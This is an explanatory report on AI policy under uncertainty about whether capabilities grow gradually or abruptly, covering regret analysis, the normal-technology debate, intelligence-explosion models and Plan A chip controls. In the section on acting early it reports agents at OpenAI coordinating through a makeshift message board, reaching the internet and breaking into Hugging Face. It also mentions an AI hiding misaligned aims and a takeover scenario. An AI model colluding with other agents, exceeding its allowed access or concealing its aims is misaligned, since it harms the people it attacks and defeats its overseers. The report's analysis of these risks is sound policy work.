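# AI policies that make sense whether capabilities grow gradually or abruptly

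## What gradual, abrupt and low-regret mean

Governments have to choose rules for artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing how quickly AI systems will keep getting more capable. If progress is slow enough, a legislature can watch what happens, debate it and pass a law in time, but if progress is much faster, it will pass the law too late. People who work on AI policy have responded in roughly three ways. Some plan for slow progress, some plan for fast progress, and others want governments to build expertise, information channels and legal powers that would be useful in both cases.

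The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, treats it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Because capabilities advance quickly and evidence about their risks comes in slowly, a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits for firm data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review calls this the "evidence dilemma".

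### The pacing problem and response time

Technology changes faster than the law that governs it, a difficulty lawyers encountered well before the current wave of AI and call the pacing problem. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) recounts Larry Downes's argument, from his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps.

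Legislating earlier has its own risks. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems with bodies, discusses the pacing problem alongside the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences and hard to change by the time they are visible. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of a law that came too soon. It was meant to anticipate home taping, but the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. They also point out that governments need years to build capacity, which includes recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers, so a government that starts once the danger is plain may start too late.

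"Slow" and "fast" need a point of comparison, and the useful one is an institution's response time, which is the time it needs to detect a change, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Growth in capability is gradual if institutions can complete all three steps before serious harm occurs, and abrupt if they can't.

Liu measures the time until a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded mechanism or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu also cautions that an authority can react quickly to everything it sees and still be far behind if it receives reports from only a small share of the places where the technology is in use.

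By these definitions, the same growth can be gradual for a company's security team that can withdraw a model in a day and abrupt for a parliament that needs two years to pass a statute. Institutions can also fall further behind technology without getting worse at their jobs. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought, negotiation and institutional calendars mostly do not. The paper illustrates this with a century of history running at ten times the speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

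### Why "discontinuous" is too narrow a word

Much of the older debate was about whether AI progress would be continuous. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress suggested, and expresses its size as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most tasks.) The group finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but regards the question as open.

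Even if AI capabilities grow without a sudden jump, they can change a great deal in the time it takes to write a rule. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) describes how this happened with generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. No project leapt ahead in between; each paper improved modestly on the last and used more computing power. If a regulator had started work on a rule about faked photographs in 2014 and taken five years, the images would have gone from a curiosity to a usable tool for fraud before the rule was finished. *Continuity assumptions* makes a similar point with a drawing of a cliff, which looks like a step from a distance but is a continuous slope up close.

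Most people who expect the fastest progress do not predict a sudden jump. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by two camps that disagree about AI's future, the AI 2027 camp says it expects progress to be continuous but rapid, and to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. A ministry that takes a year to respond would find that as hard to handle as a jump, so this report counts both as abrupt growth.

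The term "takeoff", meaning the period in which AI becomes extremely powerful, adds to the confusion. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen meanings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Under this definition, the economy could still go on to double in twelve months during a "slow" takeoff, which few governments would call slow. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that policymakers will hear "slow" and assume they have time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition is closer to what a government needs. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he calls the passage from human-level to radically superhuman AI slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years,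 and fast if it takes minutes to days, and the category affects which responses are feasible. The moderate category is the least helpful, because whether anyone can respond within a few months to a few years depends almost entirely on who is responding.

Smoothness still matters because it gives warning. If each system is only a little better than the last, its faults should show up first in weaker and less dangerous versions. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that this makes dealing with problems as they come up much more workable. A true jump would remove the chance to see those faults early. But a warning helps only those who recognise it and have time to use it, and institutions have a poor record even with steady trends. Winter and Bullock cite the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall,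 while the industry grew by about 25% a year. That was a smooth trend, with solar doubling roughly every three years, which is slow by the standards of AI.

### Growth in capability and spread through the economy

AI's capabilities and its use can grow at very different speeds. The two camps in the Asterisk essay agree that until AI can do virtually everything the best human workers do, its use will spread fairly gradually, because industries hand over tasks only as they come to trust the systems and build the necessary workflows. They disagree about what follows. The *AI as Normal Technology* side expects these barriers to keep limiting how quickly AI has effects, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

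The gap between capability and use is widest in robotics. Liu notes that, besides a capable model, a factory needs capital, safety certification, integration with the site, maintenance and a redesigned workflow. But once many machines run on a shared software platform, an update can give them all a new ability faster than the authorities for each sector can adjust, so a modest gain in capability can produce an abrupt change in use.

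Whether a government should track AI capabilities or their adoption depends on the harm it is concerned about. Job losses mostly depend on widespread adoption. A cyberattack can happen sooner because it takes only one group with access to one capable model, and an accident inside the company that built the system can also happen before adoption spreads. A person can therefore expect employment to change slowly and computer security to change quickly. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about speed arises because some people are tracking capabilities and others are tracking adoption.

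### How much changes during a response

A little arithmetic shows how response time and growth interact. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every D months, and an institution needs R months to respond. While it responds, capability grows by a factor of

2^(R/D).

The numbers below are illustrative. They are not estimates of how fast AI is improving, which is an empirical question.

| Response time (R) | Doubling time (D) | Growth during the response |
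|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months | about 3.3 times |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 times |
| 12 months | 1 month | 4,096 times |
| half a month | 1 month | about 1.4 times |

Only the ratio of R to D matters. The last two rows describe the same technology, so the difference between 4,096 and 1.4 comes entirely from how quickly the institution responds. Growth also multiplies across the stages of a response. If capability doubles every four months and an authority takes four months to notice, six to decide and two to act, capability grows by a factor of 2, then about 2.8, then about 1.4, or 8 in all. Cutting the decision from six months to two would reduce the total to 4.

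The formula also gives the time an institution has to put a rule into effect. If the rule will work as long as capability grows no more than fourfold before then, the institution has two doubling times, which is 14 months when D is seven months, eight when D is four, and two when D is one.

All this assumes a constant doubling time, but a shrinking one is more worrying. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, capability grows eightfold in seven months instead of twelve, and would become infinite at month eight. In practice, limited chips, limited electricity or slow experiments would prevent that. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* still calls this kind of curve "continuous, but fast", and an agency that measured the doubling time in month one and planned around it would be badly wrong by month seven.

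The other weakness is that capability has no natural unit. A model that scores twice as high, or can finish tasks twice as long, is not necessarily twice as dangerous. A small gain may let a model break into a hospital's network where it had narrowly failed before, while a large gain elsewhere may change nothing. The formula is useful for comparing institutions and doubling times, but it predicts harm poorly. It doesn't help with a true jump, because the harm may come before any response begins, and only preparations already in place can make a difference.

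### Regret, with a worked table

Since nobody knows whether AI capabilities will grow gradually or abruptly, a government can ask how badly each policy would turn out if the guess behind it were wrong. Decision theorists measure this as regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy available for the way capabilities actually grow. The table applies this idea to three policies under gradual and abrupt growth. The losses are invented, and higher numbers are worse. Each loss adds the harm from AI to the downsides of the policy itself, including any benefits it delays.

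| Policy | Loss if growth is gradual | Loss if growth is abrupt | Regret if gradual | Regret if abrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Require reporting | 12 | 60 | 2 | 30 | **30** |
| Impose strict licensing | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A policy's regret in each world is its loss minus the smallest loss any policy has in that world. Doing nothing is best under gradual growth, with a loss of 10, so strict licensing has a regret of 50 − 10 = 40 there. Strict licensing is best under abrupt growth, with a loss of 30, so doing nothing has a regret of 100 − 30 = 70. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is reporting, whose largest regret is 30, even though it isn't the best policy in either world.

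Reporting ranks first because the other two policies can go more badly wrong, but its regret of 30 is not small. If growth is abrupt, reporting still leaves a great deal of avoidable harm. A low-regret policy has a small regret under both gradual and abrupt growth, so reporting does not qualify in this table. Advocates tend to treat "least bad of the three" as if it meant "low-regret", but calling a policy low-regret requires evidence that its regret is small in both columns.

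Maximising expected value requires a probability for each world. If abrupt growth has a 2% chance, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss, at 11.8 compared with about 13 for reporting. At 50%, reporting has the lowest, and at 70%, licensing does, at 36 compared with 45.6 for reporting. Minimax regret gives the same answer at any odds because it doesn't use probabilities. This is useful when officials cannot agree on the odds, but it is a defect when they have good reason to think one world is far likelier.

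A third rule chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that is licensing, with a worst loss of 50, compared with 60 for reporting and 100 for doing nothing. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on the models economists use to weigh climate policy, describes minimax regret as less conservative than this rule, and that is true in this table.

All of these rules need the same three inputs, which Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*: a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world, and a single measure of welfare that gives a value to every pairing. If one action does at least as well as another in every state and better in some, the second is dominated and can be ruled out. For example, a reporting form that no official ever reads is dominated by having no form, because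 it takes effort to complete and protects nobody. Dominitz and Manski say that no rule for choosing among the remaining actions is uniquely best, and that there are at most reasonable ones. They also note that the method deals with known unknowns. It cannot assess how an action would do in a state that is missing from the list.

For AI, the hard part is finding a single measure of welfare. It has to put a delayed medicine, a failed start-up and a crippled power grid on one scale, and the result depends heavily on how they are weighted. Someone who fears a catastrophe might multiply the whole abrupt column by ten, which would raise reporting's largest regret to 300 while licensing's stayed at 40. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, are not convinced that the risks of a transformative technology exceed its potential benefits. They cite nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably caused many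 deaths by prolonging air pollution. Someone who shares that view would raise the loss from licensing in the gradual column, making licensing look worse.

The rule also has a stranger fault, which is that adding a policy it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the fourth policy is a ban on training advanced models, with a loss of 90 under gradual growth and 5 under abrupt growth. The rule rejects the ban because its largest regret is 80. But the ban lowers the best achievable loss under abrupt growth from 30 to 5, which raises reporting's largest regret to 55. The rule then picks strict licensing, whose largest regret is still 40. Whoever decides which policies to compare therefore has some influence over the result.

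### Robust decision-making

Climate researchers have made the same kind of comparison with far more than two worlds and three policies. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of the models that link the economy to the climate, found the best emissions policy for each version, and tested every policy in every version. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that maximised expected welfare when every version was given equal probability.

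The reason was that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produced an average regret about four times as high as emitting the same amount too little, and a maximum regret about fifteen times as high. Minimising regret therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a moderate policy. It favours avoiding the worse mistake, and for AI the two sides disagree about which mistake is worse. The climate result didn't depend only on extreme cases, though. When Rennels and colleagues ranked policies by average regret, the best policy was nearly identical until 2050.

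Their study uses robust decision-making, a family of methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND. These methods are meant for deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works or what numbers to put into it. Analysts ordinarily make a prediction and then pick the best policy for it. In robust decision-making, they start with a candidate policy, test it against many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. The revision often adds a signpost to watch for and an action to take if it appears.

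To apply this to the growth formula, suppose a reporting rule protects the public only if an agency acts before capability has grown fourfold, and the agency needs 12 months to act. Analysts could test doubling times from two years down to one week. The rule works until the doubling time falls below six months and fails after that. A six-month doubling time is then the signpost, and the repair might be a standing power that lets the agency act within one month, which would work until the doubling time fell below half a month. People can reach this result without agreeing on a forecast, provided they agree on what counts as failure.

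In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues for applying the approach to the most advanced AI systems. Mengesha writes that planning from a forecast tends to end in gridlock, because the parties cannot agree on the assumptions, or in overconfidence, with a plan that fails when events depart from them. Shorter response times make both problems worse. Coordination in older safety regimes developed through decades of practice, and AI may not allow time for that.

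*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises philosophical doubts about robust satisficing, a norm that often goes with this method. The norm favours a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures over one that does best in the most likely future. One worry is that it may appeal to people because of probability judgements that its users claim not to make. Doing well in most of the listed futures sounds impressive partly because readers assume the real future is probably among them. The same worry applies to the example above, since ending the range of doubling times at one week, and leaving out one day, is already a judgement about what is likely.

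## The case for planning on gradual growth

Some researchers want governments to plan mainly for the future those researchers expect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for expecting AI to transform society over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, and they do not predict that models will stop improving. They argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that adoption is slow enough for governments to keep up even if capability grows very fast. On this view, the time to respond begins when an AI system enters service, which may be long after a company first builds one that capable.

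### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that public debate tends to conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, often with changes to firms, habits and laws.

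Narayanan went through the stages for software in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference. Models became good at writing code, and companies built coding agents on top of them. Programmers first used the agents loosely, then worked out more careful methods. The industry has hardly begun the last stage, reorganising itself around the new tools, which Narayanan expects to take decades.

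Unreliability slows the passage from model to product. An agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, in which case a business can hand those tasks over. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which leaves very little that a business can hand over. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined distinguished between the two. When the team measured reliability separately, in models that three leading companies had released over about two years, it found that capability had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

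Where mistakes are dangerous, safety requirements add further delay. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. Experiences like this make hospitals and their regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

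Developers also need real-world feedback, which they can't always get quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours because losing a simulated game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further, but this took more than two decades because companies had to make each round safe before enlarging the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever knowledge comes from experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so the loop may have to run separately in each firm.

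The slowest part of adopting a new technology is reorganising work around it. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, once owners had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan sees the beginning of something similar in software, where writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job. An agent that did that part instantly would still leave the work of deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what is delivered.

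This argument is persuasive for employment and regulated industries, because several independent obstacles all slow change there, but less so for anything that can happen without involving a hospital, a factory or a regulator.

### Resilience and better information

The policy programme in *AI as Normal Technology* centres on resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. The first of its four groups of measures protects things that any shock could damage, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds capacity through research on risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, and technical expertise inside government. The third consists of defences such as early warning systems, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor call the policies in these three groups "no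 regret" because they would help whatever happens to AI.

Taken literally, that would mean zero regret under both gradual and abrupt growth, which is more than they show. Expertise and reporting cost money, and under abrupt growth a stricter policy might have prevented much more harm. Small regret is more plausible if growth is gradual.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth group is different. Its measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They include promoting competition, releasing open models, making AI widely available for defence and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while staying ready to change course, although nobody can recall a model's weights after release.

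They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They distrust policies based on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because nobody has a record or model for AI risk comparable to an insurer's data on car accidents or a poker player's calculation of odds. So they want governments to fund research into how attackers actually use AI, monitor AI use and failures, tell researchers what kinds of evidence would be useful, and count the information a rule produces as one of its benefits.

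A reviewer in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, reads the argument as implying that new AI safety laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature. The proponents' opposition to licensing fits that reading. But some measures they support, including transparency requirements and the reporting of adverse events, would probably require new laws.

### Why they think restrictions can backfire

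Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include export controls, licences to build or distribute advanced models, and bans on open-weight models. Such policies appeal to people worried about superintelligence because a government can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands.

Part of their objection is practical. The methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become more intrusive over time. They also think the restrictions would do damage even where they worked:

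- If only a few models exist, many applications depend on each one, and a single flaw exposes them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for the same reason.
- Fewer outside researchers can study the models closely enough to find their faults.
- A hospital's security staff may lose a tool for finding holes in their own systems, while a determined attacker trains a substitute.
- If a model's weights leak, a government that relied on scarcity may have neglected its other defences.

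In May 2026 they returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers justified exceptional restrictions. They say an intervention becomes more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons could target a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that rivals can match the leading models within months. If restrictions gain a country only a few months, how well it uses that time to prepare matters most.

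They do not oppose every restriction. They call US export controls on chips a modest intervention and accept that tests before release could give defenders more time.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the same essay that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so on security they rely on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and came to be used mainly for defence, even though they were free to everyone. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the change to AI.

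Building resilience also takes time. A legislature has to find the money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of organisations have to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the US federal government is not known for doing this well, and that politicians are drawn to restrictions partly because the executive can impose them alone. If securing hospitals takes years and attackers' tools improve in months, capability growth is abrupt for hospitals, regardless of how fast employment changes.

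In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also presents resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. A government can accept this view without accepting the case against restrictions, because it can both harden a power grid and limit access to a dangerous model.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a direct reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine the pace. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis predictor, but its doctors can start consulting a chatbot without asking anyone. The group's forecast depends most on the military, governments and the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation when they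 use their newest models for their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, but the AI Futures Project considers the military central to any arms race.

The group also doubts that learning from the real world has a fixed speed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The group argues that self-driving cars took decades probably because present AI needs far more data than a person does, and that future AI may need less. This is a good objection to one of the speed limits, although a teenager also brings many years' experience of moving around the world. It is a weaker objection to limits that come from waiting for results. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however efficiently anyone learns from the data.

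The second dispute is about risks that may be far off. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They therefore see no need to plan beyond the world of advanced AI that they describe. They give no dates, so the AI Futures Project guesses from the analogy that they have 50 to 100 years in mind. It replies that even this would not justify waiting, since people now wish that earlier generations had prescribed fewer antibiotics and built more houses. The group also argues that being very uncertain about a danger does not justify acting as if one were sure of safety. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators thought a pandemic too speculative to worry about because nobody had yet shown that the new coronavirus would spread as well in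 other countries as it had in China.

The group objects to only part of the programme. It also supports transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". The two sides later wrote the joint essay in Asterisk.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that most of the reply was not about what they had argued, and declined to respond to it point by point. On adoption, they said that having access to a product is different from using it, and that many doctors who report using AI use it to transcribe notes. On speed limits, they said that the obstacles are outside AI systems, so an AI that improved its own design would not remove them. They did not respond to the argument about learning to drive.

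On distant risks, they said that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the other side's worldview. Because AI's social effects are hard to predict, they want resilient institutions that can react to surprises. This answer is reasonable for preparations that work against many dangers, such as backups for a power grid, but weaker for preparations that are specific to very advanced AI and take years to complete.

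### What would show that they are wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. The regret of a government that relies on it could therefore be very large. In the joint essay, they accept that their view would have failed if strong general AI were built and deployed within a decade. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

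They barely discussed that possibility in 2025 but have paid it much more attention in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity makes future effects unlike past ones. He took the prospect seriously but denied that it would automatically lead to superintelligence. A cure for cancer, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects that society needs evidence on. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and call resilience the most neglected defence.

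Their own evidence so far comes from a test that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

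Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. The researchers say that newer models or better software around them might change the result. There was also only one round of tests, in mid-2026, so the results don't show how fast the agents are improving.

Even agents that could do such research might run into other bottlenecks, and here Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole process speeds up by

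1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI makes part of AI research a hundred times faster. If that part is half of the work, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If it is 90% of the work, research goes about nine times as fast, and if it is 99%, about 50 times. The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall pace until little of it is left, and then the pace rises steeply. So even if bottlenecks kept progress slow for years, that would be weak evidence that they will continue to.

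## The case for planning on abrupt growth

Few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply inside an AI company, where research is already digital and a team can often measure quickly whether a change helped. People who plan for abrupt growth expect it to start there. If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement could help produce the next, and years of progress might happen in months.

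*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and called the result an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), makes the current case. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years and that an explosion could follow, though they don't claim that it will.

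### How the loop works

The loop starts when AI systems add to a company's research labor by taking on tasks such as writing code and running experiments. The extra labor helps the company find better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways to run models. The company uses these improvements to build a new system that can do more of the research and needs less computing for each task, so the same chips can run more copies of it. The company puts the new system to work almost at once, and the next round begins with more and better researchers. Better chips would also help, but they take years to design and manufacture, so the argument for the fastest growth relies on software alone.

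Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least a million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace, this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years of full automation.

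More researchers don't guarantee shorter rounds, because the easy discoveries run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the loop would keep accelerating with no more people or chips. Suppose a company's training methods become 1% more efficient. The amount of further improvement it makes each month then changes by E per cent, where

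E = a + b × c.

Here a is the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, b is the effect of more capable AI on that search, and c is the effect of more efficient methods on AI's capability. Progress accelerates if E is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, E is 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the one before. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 0.9, E becomes 1.12, and each doubling takes about 8% less time than the last. So a steady improvement in one link can make a slowing process start to accelerate.

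Cunningham and colleagues find, on rough data, that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is still too weak to sustain itself. They estimate that a one-point gain on an index of AI capability raises research productivity by about 9%. That figure is rising, but it would have to reach 15% for the loop to sustain itself. For the case where AI research is fully automated, Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put a related measure, whose threshold is 1, between 1.2 and 1.9. If the measure stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

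### Where it could stall

Many things could prevent abrupt growth, including a shortage of chips. Testing an idea takes chips as well as researchers, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two models of how much this would limit progress. In one, extra research labour can largely make up for scarce chips. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so a million AI researchers would be mostly idle for lack of chips. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell which model is more accurate.

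Data is another possible limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies work around this limit by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a program and see whether it runs better. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. The loop might therefore produce systems that are very good at improving AI but much less good at curing disease. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow and broad capabilities.

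In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates AI's efficiency (how much research it does with a given amount of computing) from its capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Efficiency gains alone eventually stall, as Amdahl's law predicts, because the tasks left to humans limit progress, but capability gains shrink the share of those tasks. This is the best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks, but it works only if AI can eventually do the last human tasks, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good evidence on which ones it will be able to do. They also note that a training run can take three months or more, which would limit the pace unless companies can keep improving the same model after its main training.

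A fast loop is therefore a serious possibility, though there is no agreed estimate of its probability. The case for planning on it depends as much on what would happen to a government that waited as on how likely it is.

### Why they want to act early

Companies use their most capable systems internally first, so outsiders could learn late that a company had automated most of its research. The company itself may not know everything its systems are doing. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI involving about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

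A government that noticed in time would still need people and equipment. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under an international agreement is one to two years from being ready. Each year of delay also makes compliance with the agreement harder to check, because there are more chips to find and China gets closer to making all of its own. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

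The last reason is that some mistakes may be permanent. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says a capable system with the wrong aims might realise this and hide it until it no longer had to. Ordinary engineering would then fail, because it relies on seeing a fault and fixing it. Even without hidden aims, AI may speed up threats more than defences. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

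### From AI 2027 to Plan A

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project illustrated this argument with AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which the US and China race each other into an intelligence explosion. In one ending AI takes over, and in the other a small group of people gains permanent control of it. Alexander, a co-author, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. That counts in its favour, but it is little evidence that the later, stranger steps will follow. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028.

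AI 2027 offered no policy programme. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), a guest post on the project's blog, Marsh began to supply one by sorting strategies into four plans. In Plan A, the US and China agree to slow down and verify that the other is complying. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for safety research, sabotaging rival projects if they won't cooperate. Plans C and D leave the matter to companies, which worry somewhat about safety in Plan C and simply race in Plan D.

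Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest plan and the least likely to happen, and recommends steps that would keep it possible. Congress would set up a joint committee, for perhaps two years, with power to summon the heads of AI companies. The executive would build a registry of AI chips, with their owners and locations, and pay for the development of equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies would resist an order to unplug their chips because it would end most of their revenue, so Marsh wants a less drastic option ready. Marsh is unsure whether export controls even help, because a larger American lead might push China towards a deal or persuade Washington that it doesn't need one.

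In July 2026 the group published the full version, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Since neither trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Alexander describes three steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments can order them to supply licensed customers only and send inspectors to check.
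2. They find the existing chips. Most sit in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The planners expect to trace 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's machines and monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing.

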